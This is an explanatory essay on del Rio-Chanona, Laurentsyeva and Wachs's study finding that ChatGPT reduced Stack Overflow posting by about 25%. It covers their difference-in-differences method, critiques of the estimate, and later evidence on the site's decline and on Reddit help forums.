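# R. Maria del Rio-Chanona's argument that large language models erode digital public goods and training data

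## The argument and its background

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word in vast collections of text, much of it written by people for one another on public websites. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, millions of people could ask it questions they would earlier have typed into a search engine or a forum. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs argue that this shift slows the growth of open knowledge on the web and of the text available to train later models. They presented the argument in a July 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, and published a revised version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, in the journal PNAS Nexus in September 2024. Their evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's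 questions.

Del Rio-Chanona, who took her doctorate in mathematics at Oxford, is a Lecturer in Computer Science at University College London. According to her profile page at Cambridge's Bennett School, she uses network science, language models and simulations of many interacting agents to study how AI, the Covid-19 pandemic and the net-zero transition affect jobs and the economy. Her co-authors are Laurentsyeva, who works in the economics faculty of LMU Munich, and Wachs, who works in network science at Corvinus University of Budapest. The three conceived the idea, analysed the data and wrote the paper together.

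### Stack Overflow as a digital public good

A programmer whose code fails can post a question on Stack Overflow and attach up to five tags, fixed labels such as the name of a programming language. Other users post answers, often several per question, and debate their merits in the comments. Registered users vote questions and answers up or down. These votes affect how high a post ranks in users' feeds and in search results, and earn its author reputation points, the site's public measure of a user's standing. People answer partly to earn points and the respect of other programmers, and partly because a strong record helps them find work.

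By June 2023 this activity had left an archive of more than 58 million questions and answers, which anyone could read or download in full. Economists call a good public if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues hold that the archive has both properties, since anyone with an internet connection can read an answer and build on it without using it up. Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* (2026), agree, but point out that a private company governs the archive. It therefore stays open only as long as company policy allows.

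People who post coding questions online usually just want working code. The public record of their questions and the answers is a by-product, which helps others who hit the same error later. Del Rio-Chanona's whole argument depends on what happens to that record.

Stack Overflow's content suits the training of language models very well. A thread pairs a problem in ordinary words with code meant to solve it, and the votes show which solutions other programmers found useful. By 2024 OpenAI had partnered with Stack Overflow and the discussion site Reddit, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues take as a sign that model developers still need this kind of text.

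### The five links

The argument is a chain, and each step depends on the one before:

1. People substitute. A programmer with a problem asks a chatbot in private instead of posting a question in public.
2. The forum therefore publishes fewer questions and answers.
3. The exchange survives only in the private logs of the company that runs the chatbot.
4. Later models have less new human writing to learn from.
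5. The company with the logs gains on its rivals, who have lost a shared source of text and cannot see the private one.

The team measured the fall in publishing by counting weekly posts on Stack Overflow and on four comparison sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. They estimated that Stack Overflow's activity had dropped by about 25% relative to those sites within six months. They had no record of individuals asking ChatGPT instead of posting, so they inferred this substitution from the timing of the fall, its size in different programming languages, and a survey in which ChatGPT users reported contributing less to Stack Overflow than similar programmers who did not use it. Del Rio-Chanona describes the shift to asking ChatGPT privately as something the study "hypothesized" in *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow*, a press release that the Complexity Science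 Hub in Vienna issued and the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford reprinted.

The other three steps are inference. The team did not examine any chatbot company's logs. In the preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues asserted that conversations with ChatGPT are OpenAI's exclusive property and that only OpenAI will be able to learn from them. In the published version, they wrote more generally that such data belong to the owners of the models. They based the claim about the effect on later models on other researchers' experiments, including work on model collapse (the loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models learn from the output of earlier ones). They based the claim about an advantage over rivals on the economics of increasing returns.

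Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors softened their wording between the 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper. In 2023 they wrote that chatbots "will displace" the human behaviour that produced their training data, and in 2024 that chatbots "could" displace it. They first called machine-written text an ineffective substitute for human writing, and later "likely" an ineffective one. The published version also acknowledges that research on synthetic data, meaning training data that models produce, is still under way. Their estimate of the fall in posts barely changed.

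The claim about private logs needs a further qualification, because knowledge in those logs can still reach other people. Vincent and Pham observe that people who use AI to write code leave detailed records of their work with the companies, which can train on those records and sell the improved model back to the public below cost. One programmer's solution may therefore help another who never sees it. Vincent and Pham call the result a subsidised club good, meaning that many people can share it without using it up, but its owner can deny them access. If the company raised the price or withdrew the service, the public would have no archive to fall back on. They also note that copies of some of these exchanges remain on users' own machines, so users could in principle publish them. On this account, knowledge still circulates, but the public has no assurance that it will continue to do so.

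Posting fell less in programming languages with few users, where a chatbot has seen fewer examples and gives less help. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count this as one limited reason for optimism, since it suggests that public discussion of such languages will continue. If models ran short of fresh material on a new tool, its users would presumably have to ask each other again, which would slow the loss of public discussion. How much discussion recovered would depend on whether enough people were still on the forum to answer.

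### The paradox of re-use

The worry predates chatbots. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described a "paradox of re-use". Services such as Google's search engine use Wikipedia's articles to answer people directly, which reduces the need to visit Wikipedia. Google had begun to show panels of facts and summaries, many drawn from Wikipedia's text, beside its list of links.

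McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, tested this by experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that silently removed the Wikipedia-based panels from some people's search results and left them in place for others. In 438 searches on set topics, participants went on to Wikipedia 11.1% of the time when the panels were shown and 20.5% of the time when they were hidden. Participants also named Google as their source in 52% of responses with the panels, compared with 9% without them.

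Wikipedia recruits its editors from among its visitors and raises most of its money through banners on its pages, so some in the community feared a "death spiral" in which fewer visits lead to fewer edits and then worse articles. McMahon and colleagues showed that re-use of Wikipedia's content reduces visits, but they did not follow anyone long enough to learn whether it also reduces contributions or worsens articles. They also acknowledged Wikimedia Foundation figures showing a slight rise in Google's share of Wikipedia's traffic.

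Nick Vincent, who had worked on the paradox of reuse as a doctoral student, applied it to chatbots in *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*, a post on the blog nmvg. It appeared soon after ChatGPT's release, months before the preprint. He expected the effect to be worse with chatbots because users would see fewer links and because the answers drew on many more communities than just Wikipedia. In his hypothetical example, one of every hundred people who search for the answer to a programming question becomes a contributor, and a chatbot that answers all hundred directly could reduce that one to zero.

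Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues adopted the term in the published version and gave a similar reason, that search engines had partly eased the problem by putting links to sources in their panels, whereas chatbots were much less likely to link to anything. They had also argued in the preprint that firms had long built products on data from Wikipedia or Stack Overflow, but that those products had generally not replaced the sites.

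The point about links is now dated because, as Vincent and Pham recount, chatbots later acquired web search and began to show their sources, which put them in much the same position as search engines. But Vincent and Pham distinguish two causes of harm. A service can use a site's content without credit, and it can compete with the site for people's limited time. Links address only the first. A programmer whose code now runs has little reason to click on a source, however prominently the chatbot displays it. Wikipedia's recent traffic is at least consistent with this. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributes the fall to generative AI and to AI summaries in search results.

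Stack Overflow is more exposed than Wikipedia in one respect, because losing a visit can also mean losing a contribution. When a programmer takes a new problem to a chatbot instead, Stack Overflow immediately loses the question and any answers it would have drawn. Someone who reads a summary on Google leaves the Wikipedia article unchanged, and any damage comes later, if fewer readers become editors.

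### Other predicted losses

Open knowledge is used by human readers as well as for training AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research finding that Wikipedia readers in developing countries more often come to learn for its own sake and read articles in greater detail. If the open web shrinks while access to AI stays unequal, these readers would lose a free source and might have no substitute. The authors think this could widen gaps in growth and innovation between countries.

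Contributors who turn to chatbots instead of posting publicly stand to lose a way to prove their skill. Employers can inspect a programmer's answers on Stack Overflow, and investors treat a firm's contributions to open-source software as evidence of what it can do. A private conversation with a chatbot provides no such evidence. The authors concede that the wish to display their skill may keep some people posting. However, the display becomes less useful as the audience shrinks.

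They also expect the range of ideas and tools to narrow, and cite as a precedent research suggesting that online search pushed science towards consensus and narrower topics. Chatbots probably favour well-established views, and their users do less of the searching that sometimes turns up something unexpected. A chatbot also helps most with the programming languages most common in its training data, so a programmer has a reason to stay with a popular language even where a newer one would do the job better. Counts of posts on Stack Overflow cannot confirm any of this, but *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, provides some support. It found that AI tends to improve individuals' creative performance while reducing the diversity of what people produce collectively.

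On remedies, del Rio-Chanona and her coauthors on the Stack Overflow paper mostly ask how to reward people for contributing to public goods. They mention evidence that contributions rise with unemployment, but dismiss as unsatisfying the idea that people who lose their jobs to automation will fill the gap.

### Later statements

Del Rio-Chanona has since extended the argument and has not withdrawn any of it in her public statements. In the Complexity Science Hub's press release on the published paper, which INET Oxford reprinted, she kept the paper's "may" when she warned that "there may not be enough public data to train models in the future".

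Her fullest later statement is *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025), which sets out five open questions after a workshop at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Del Rio-Chanona is one of 24 authors, so the paper is better evidence of what she endorses than of what she would write alone. It opens its questions with the Stack Overflow result and infers from it a risk of "undersupply", meaning that the digital commons may receive too little new and updated content as people turn to closed chatbots and as summaries in search engines cut traffic to other sites. The authors stress that this should worry AI developers as much as anyone.

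In the Stack Overflow study, the supply of public writing shrinks because people stop contributing. Noroozian and colleagues describe a second way it can shrink, in which site owners close off what people have already written because they object to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. These barriers are crude and can also keep out researchers and web archives. Crawlers also cost sites money. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, they accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic, and the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. Machine-written text posted on open sites adds a third pressure, because volunteers must find and check it, and it could contribute to model collapse if developers unknowingly train on it.

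The same paper gives more attention to possible gains. Generative AI could translate open collections, improve the catalogue data that make them searchable, and support creative work that later returns to the commons. Including these gains moderates the argument, but the authors still see the danger of undersupply as unresolved.

Most of del Rio-Chanona's recent work is on other subjects. The 2024 article is the only title on this subject in INET Oxford's list of her publications, which runs to October 2026 but omits the workshop paper. The later entries are about labour markets, decarbonisation and complexity economics.

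## How the study measured ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow were falling long before ChatGPT's release, from roughly 110,000 at the start of 2016 to roughly 60,000 by 2022, or by about 7,000 each year. Within six months of the release, they had dropped to about 40,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this drop as more than five years' worth of the earlier decline, but by their own figures it is about three years' worth (20,000 posts at 7,000 a year). In percentage terms, which allow for the site's smaller size by 2022, it is between four and five years' worth. The decline clearly sped up, but raw counts alone cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that reduced posting on technical forums in the same months.

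### Difference-in-differences

To separate the two, the team used difference-in-differences, a method for estimating an event's effect when researchers can't run an experiment. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts a famous example, Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in the two states in February and November of that year, then subtracted Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's. They assumed that without the increase, employment in New Jersey would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both states equally, such as a recession.

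This reasoning assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. But *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that trends can run parallel before an event and still diverge afterwards for unrelated reasons.

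The scale used to measure changes also matters. If a large forum falls from 1,000 posts a day to 900 and a small one from 100 to 90, their trends are parallel in percentages because both lose 10%, but the large forum loses ten times as many posts. According to *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025), trends that are parallel on one scale typically are not on another, and in most applications the estimated effect changes with the scale. Del Rio-Chanona's team used proportional changes, which suit sites of very unequal size.

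### The four comparison sites

The team needed forums that resembled Stack Overflow but whose users had less reason or less opportunity to use ChatGPT. It chose two forums because of their language and two because of their subject.

Russian Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault cover the same programming topics as Stack Overflow. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so programmers there had to get around the restriction, for instance with a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. The team judged that this would slow adoption but not prevent it. The other two sites are Mathematics, which takes university-level questions, and MathOverflow, which takes research-level ones. ChatGPT was available to most of their users but not much help to them, because the free version then scored at or below the 20th percentile on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

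All four sites are far smaller than Stack Overflow. By June 2023, Mathematics had 3.5 million posts, Russian Stack Overflow had 900,000, and MathOverflow and Segmentfault had about 300,000 each. The team copied Segmentfault's posts from the site and took the rest from a public archive. It counted each site's weekly posts from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, which gave 370 observations. This period excludes the surge in posting early in the Covid-19 pandemic and its reversal in 2021. The data and code are public, in del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs's *Replication materials* (2024).

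### The regression and the 15% average

The team then fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

- **Postsₚₜ** is the number of questions and answers on site *p* in week *t*. Taking the logarithm makes equal percentage changes count equally on large and small sites.
- **αₚ** is a constant for each site, which absorbs lasting differences in size.
- **λₜ** is a constant for each week, which absorbs whatever moved all five sites together, such as a shared holiday.
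- **Treatedₚₜ** equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of 27 November 2022 onwards, and 0 in every other case.
- **β** is the estimated effect: how far Stack Overflow's posting moved, relative to the comparison sites, after ChatGPT's release.
- **εₚₜ** is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of β was −0.163. Because the equation is in logarithms, this means posting on Stack Overflow was e^(−0.163), or about 0.85, times the level expected from the comparison sites, a fall of about 15%. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.058, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 5% to 24%.

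In the preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported a 16% fall, from a coefficient of −0.170. They used data from January 2019 onwards, gave each site its own straight-line trend, and replaced the logarithm with a similar function that can handle weeks without posts. In the published paper, they kept the longer period and the site trends as robustness checks. They also tried other outcome measures and left out the Russian and Chinese sites, and report that the result held. The close match between the two versions is reassuring, because a straight-line trend should absorb any steady drift between Stack Overflow and the other sites.

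The result for questions alone is weaker. The coefficient was −0.105, a 10% fall, with a standard error of 0.060. If ChatGPT had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time, and most researchers want that figure below 5%. The weakness matters because a fall in questions is the most direct sign that people are using ChatGPT instead. Posts include both questions and answers, so the result also implies that answers fell more than questions did. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, a separate analysis, used several other designs and found a larger fall in questions, averaging 14% and reaching 28% by May 2023. Questions therefore probably did fall, but the four-site comparison measures the fall imprecisely.

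### How the estimate reaches 25%

The 15% is an average over six months in which people were still discovering ChatGPT. To follow the effect over time, the team replaced the single β with a separate coefficient for each week, measured against the week before the release. The coefficients for earlier weeks check for parallel trends, because they would drift if Stack Overflow had already been diverging from the other sites. The team judged that the sites had developed similarly before the release.

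Activity on Stack Overflow began a steady relative decline around the eighth week after ChatGPT's release. The estimated decline levelled off at around 25% by late April 2023, about when traffic to ChatGPT peaked. Gradual adoption of ChatGPT would produce this pattern, but so would any other influence that built up on Stack Overflow over the same months, which is why the team's other tests matter.

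### Which posts disappeared

The public record would have lost little if ChatGPT had replaced only weak or repetitive questions. To test this, the team sorted posts by upvotes minus downvotes five weeks after publication. The share of questions with a negative score stayed flat. The share with a positive score rose slightly and briefly, mostly offset by a fall in the share with a score of zero. The proportions for answers did not change. A difference-in-differences test on votes per post also showed no effect. Duplicate questions cannot explain much of the fall in posting, since they make up only about 3% of posts.

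Votes are a crude measure of quality, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge. If chatbots were handling the easier questions, the remaining ones would probably have become harder, but votes cannot show whether they did.

The team also split posts by how many times the author had posted before. It had no such data for Segmentfault, so these estimates use the other three comparison sites.

| Author's earlier posts | Weekly posts before ChatGPT | Coefficient | Relative fall |
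|---|---|---|---|
| None (new) | 9,500 | −0.083 | 8% |
| 1–10 (inexperienced) | almost 20,000 | −0.245 | 22% |
| 11–100 (experienced) | 17,500 | −0.254 | 22% |
| More than 100 (expert) | 16,000 | −0.168 | 15% |

Beginners' questions were not the main loss, although a separate study of Stack Overflow by Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall among new users. Experienced and expert users cut back more on answers than on questions, which del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors link to the site's shrinking audience.

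The clearest evidence linking the decline to ChatGPT comes from comparing programming languages. The team estimated how the weekly trend in posts about each of 69 languages changed after ChatGPT's release. The comparison sites label their posts differently, so the team instead measured each language against its own earlier trend and seasonal pattern. Posting fell for most languages, with some of the largest declines in Python and JavaScript. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics cards, rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. The team attributes this rise to growing interest in AI.

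The team then compared these changes with the number of projects using each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and one source of ChatGPT's training data. Posting tended to fall more for languages with more projects, with a correlation of −0.45. This is the pattern expected if programmers use ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, since ChatGPT helps most with these languages. The correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation between languages unexplained. Programmers' salaries showed no clear relationship with the fall.

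The team also used Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers to compare individual ChatGPT users with non-users. They compared regular users with non-users of similar age, experience, education, country, industry and programming language. Among respondents who had contributed at least once, ChatGPT users were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute weekly, a relative difference of 2.7%. This difference is in the same direction as the main result but far too small to account for it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so the survey missed many of the people who had left the site. They also accept that a single survey cannot establish cause. People who already posted less may have been quicker to try ChatGPT.

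### Is 25% a lower bound?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% relative fall in posting as a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect, because their method measures only the gap between Stack Overflow and the other sites. Any reduction in posting that ChatGPT caused on the other sites would make that gap smaller. For instance, if ChatGPT had reduced posting on those sites by 5%, a relative fall of 25% would mean a true fall of about 29% on Stack Overflow.

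Some evidence suggests that people got around the restrictions in Russia and China. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, searched the abstracts of scientific preprints for wording typical of ChatGPT. By August 2023 they detected it in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. If Chinese programmers got around the restrictions as readily, Segmentfault was losing questions to ChatGPT too, and the true effect on Stack Overflow was larger than 25%. But this would also undermine the team's reason for choosing Segmentfault. If ChatGPT was as popular with programmers in China as elsewhere, something other than access must explain why activity fell further on Stack Overflow. Bao and colleagues studied only scientists, who may have had a particular reason to want help writing in English, so their figures don't show how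 many programmers used ChatGPT.

The lower bound also holds only if nothing else hit Stack Overflow harder than the other sites, and Stack Overflow changed its own rules during these months. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, it banned answers written with the chatbot and let moderators suspend users for a first offense. In *GPT on the platform*, a June 2023 post by staff of the company that runs the site, Philippe reported that among people who posted three or more answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4% to 6.6% after the ban. The number of these frequent answerers, who had written about half of all answers, fell by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Staff suspected that many suspensions were mistaken. They also noted that the number of new questions per frequent answerer was still rising, so a shortage of questions had not driven these people away. They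 presented these findings as operational data, not as a formal study.

The site also made new users wait 30 minutes between their first posts instead of three. Staff argued that this would have caused a single drop, not the continuing decline they saw. Henry Ecker, a user, disagreed. He calculated that a newcomer earning one upvote per answer would need at least six hours to get past the limit, up from 36 minutes, and thought the frustration could permanently discourage people.

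If these measures affected Stack Overflow more than the comparison sites, the estimate of ChatGPT's effect includes the difference. That is correct in one sense, because Stack Overflow introduced the measures in response to ChatGPT. The 25% could therefore be a fair estimate of the release's total effect and still overstate how much activity fell because people chose a chatbot over the forum, since suspended answerers did not make that choice. Answers fell more than questions, which fits this concern. The pattern across languages suggests that suspensions are not the whole explanation, unless moderators also suspended more people in the popular languages.

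ChatGPT-written posts that moderators missed would hide part of the fall in human writing, but there were probably too few to matter much. Philippe estimated about 700 a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of answers, and no more than 100 a week by June.

The study had only one affected site, Stack Overflow, which makes chance hard to rule out. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated comparisons between one affected unit and 100 others when there was no real effect. A standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. That test grouped observations by site to calculate standard errors, while del Rio-Chanona's team grouped them by month, so the 84% figure doesn't apply directly to their study. But with one affected site, it is still hard to tell how far Stack Overflow might have drifted from the others without ChatGPT.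 Having four comparison sites doesn't solve this, because even if all five were equally likely to fall furthest, Stack Overflow would do so one time in five. A better check is to repeat the analysis at dates before ChatGPT existed. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for Reddit communities and found "effects" as large as the published ones.

The 25% is a reasonable central estimate of how far Stack Overflow fell behind the other sites. These problems could make it too high or too low, so "lower bound" is too strong a description.

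### Why the estimate stops in May 2023

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had post counts up to spring 2024, by which time Stack Overflow was down to about 30,000 posts a week, but they did not extend their estimate that far. Better models had appeared by then, including open ones and others that people in Russia and China could use, and chatbots had become much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites could no longer stand in for a world without chatbots. The team still took the continuing fall as a further sign that 25% was a lower bound. Without a valid comparison, though, researchers cannot use the later counts to separate the effect of chatbots from the decline already under way.

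## Stack Overflow's later decline and the follow-up studies

Stack Overflow received 969 new questions in September 2026. In November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, that many arrived in under seven hours. Both figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German website for IT professionals, gives these monthly totals:

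| Month | New questions | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 | −47% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −77% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −77% |

October 2026 stood at 808 questions by the 24th, so it was heading for about 1,000.

The totals change with the date of the query because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, report 25,566 questions for December 2024, 43% more than the table shows. The count for July 2026 dropped from 1,442 to 1,175 between two queries at most a few months apart. Questions from recent months have had less time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper than the table suggests. These discrepancies matter little next to the 99% drop since ChatGPT's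 release.

The evidence on visits is older. According to Pang and colleagues, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that daily visits fell by 12% after ChatGPT's release. Others reported that traffic had halved, but in August 2023 the company called that inaccurate. Visits and questions needn't fall together, because old answers go on attracting readers from search engines long after people have stopped asking anything new.

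### How much of the fall is due to AI

Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% from their 2014 peak before ChatGPT was released, or about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Even if the decline had sped up to 20% a year for unrelated reasons, it would have received more than 46,000. The earlier trend therefore accounts for only a small part of the decline after 2022.

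Many programmers blame the site itself for the earlier decline. In an October 2026 discussion on the forum Hacker News, summarised by KIberblick, they complained that other users were quick to close questions, dismissed them as duplicates and were rude to beginners. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, from about 2020 developers joined programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed, and Stack Overflow did little in response to this competition.

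Relations between the company and its volunteers were also poor. Moderators went on strike in 2023 over unclear rules on AI-written content, and some users protested in 2024 when the company made its deal with OpenAI. The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* connects the volunteers' grievances to tensions that predate generative AI.

Strict moderation was not new in 2022, so it cannot by itself explain why the yearly decline went from 7% to almost 60% over the next two years. It may well have made the site easier to abandon. Programmers who had tolerated closed questions because they had no better alternative could now get an answer from a language model in seconds.

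Coding assistants such as GitHub's Copilot, which work inside the programmer's editor, are a rival to ChatGPT as an explanation for the decline, but they are consistent with del Rio-Chanona's argument. That argument is about people asking a machine in private, and the effect on the public record is the same whichever machine they ask. Discord is a rival explanation to the argument itself, because it draws questions away from the open web without involving AI.

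A decline in a forum's activity can also cause further decline. When there are fewer questions, experts have less reason to visit, and slower or missing answers then drive away the people who still ask. By 2026 this may have accounted for much of the decline, even if chatbots set it off. The later counts therefore support the direction of the 2024 estimate far better than they support any particular figure for how much of the decline came from people using chatbots instead.

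### The company's reply

After the September count drew wide attention, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community published a reply on 29 October 2026, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces. The vice-president accuses critics of confusing "a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge and of the company. In the company's 2026 survey of developers, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. The company adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. It also points to its business products and a new exchange where AI agents can share solutions.

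None of this contradicts the counts. The archive has survived, and programmers may see its contents through other tools, but del Rio-Chanona is concerned with whether anyone is adding to it. The 64% is also a poor guide to how many people have left. Stack Overflow (2026) reports 30,903 responses to the survey, compared with 89,184 in 2023. If Stack Overflow again recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, as it did in 2023, the survey would have missed many of the programmers who no longer visit the site.

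### Which questions disappeared

The company is right that the remaining questions are harder. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not settle this in 2024, because votes are a poor measure of difficulty. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python into three levels of difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex.

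These are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the Python figures held for the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. That would mean Stack Overflow lost most of its hard questions too, whether because of chatbots or something else.

Other researchers see a similar shift in the first months. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes work by Neha Sharma of the Wharton School, who found that routine questions appeared to move to AI tools while more novel ones still needed people. Kaye reports in *Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find* that Martin Quinn and Dominik Gutt reached much the same conclusion about casual users across Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

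Han and colleagues also tested whether people stopped asking about the topics on which models had the most training data. After ChatGPT's release, topics that had been common on the site made up a smaller share of questions, and rare topics made up a larger share. The same test on data from 2019–2022 showed no such shift. This fits the earlier finding that posting fell most in the programming languages with the most public code.

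Their further claim, that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in data-rich topics, has weaker support. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions grew by 0.13 percentage points under common tags and by 0.11 points under rare ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. A real change is harder to detect under rare tags because they cover very few questions.

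### Who left

Burtch, Lee and Chen found that the fall in participation was concentrated among newer users, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell least among first-time posters. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found a 22% fall among people with one to ten earlier posts, many of whom would count as new under a looser definition. Unlike del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Burtch and colleagues compared the site with itself a year earlier, so any decline in newcomers that was already under way would have added to their estimate.

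According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University studied seven Stack Exchange communities and found that, in those whose questions AI handles best, the share of new members still active a year later fell by nearly half after ChatGPT became available. The regulars' activity hardly changed. Because some newcomers become the next experts, a community like that can look healthy for years and then run out of people to replace the regulars.

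Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for a working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. Users with low reputation tended to leave first, but departures among those with high reputation sped up and the gap narrowed, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Ching's explanation is "signal compression", in which real expertise no longer stands out once anyone can produce an expert-looking answer, so experts stop making the effort.

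There are reasons to doubt that explanation, though not to doubt that the departures happened. Stack Overflow suspended many frequent answerers in the same period, some probably by mistake. Also, if expertise had stopped standing out, askers should have become less likely to choose experts' answers.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found the opposite. They divided everyone who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT into those who mostly asked and those who mostly answered. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of answers that askers marked as accepted rose by about two percentage points for the habitual answerers and fell by two percentage points for the habitual askers. The experts still stood out, at least to askers, but they had lost an audience and with it the chance to earn as many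 points as before.

Kim and colleagues also report that habitual askers began to answer more, and that their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. They suggest that AI enabled contributions from people who had previously lacked the knowledge or confidence. But in their own breakdown, much of the increase seems to come from less active answerers stopping, which raised the average for those who remained. Of the habitual askers who had also answered questions before ChatGPT, 4,506 stopped answering and 2,802 continued at almost exactly their old rate. Those who stopped had answered less to begin with. Only 611 people started answering for the first time.

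Their study had no comparison site, so it cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from those of other events that winter. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, by Xue and colleagues, does not entirely settle the size of the effect either. Its comparisons were all within Stack Overflow, and an earlier conference version put the average fall at 2.6% rather than 14%.

### Reddit and the placebo dates

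*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, by Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki of New York University Abu Dhabi, is the most serious challenge to this literature. It compares 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information with 90 hobby communities of similar size. The first group includes forums on law, tax, personal finance and computer trouble. The second includes forums on knitting and houseplants, where people mostly post projects and photographs that a chatbot cannot replace.

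Ibrahim and Zaki compared the number of posts from December 2022 to May 2023 with the number in the same six months a year earlier, to remove seasonal swings. Posting in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. The result is consistent with no change, but not with the fall of 8% or more that Gao and Hahn had reported for Reddit advice forums.

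Before seeing the results, the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more. They can exclude even much smaller falls because the estimate happened to be positive, so the interval supports their case somewhat more strongly than the design alone would suggest.

They then repeated the whole analysis using 66 placebo launch dates, all before ChatGPT existed. A sound comparison should show no effect at these dates, and any effect it does show is drift. The 66 results averaged almost exactly zero for the informational communities, but all 66 were negative for six communities built on idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations.

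The method detected no effect of ChatGPT's release on posts in those curiosity communities. Posts fell by 18% relative to the hobby groups after the release (*p* = 0.002), but they had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years, so the drop is not evidence of substitution.

Post counts could have held steady while human posting fell if machines had written some of the posts. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore ran 274,411 posts through a detector that scores how predictable the wording is to a language model. To estimate how much machine-written text would change the score, they had four chatbots write posts to match real ones. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the machine-written share rose by two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. It would have had to rise by 5.1 points to hide an 8.3% fall in human posting. By the same calculation,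 hiding a fall as large as Stack Overflow's 25% would take a rise of about 22 points.

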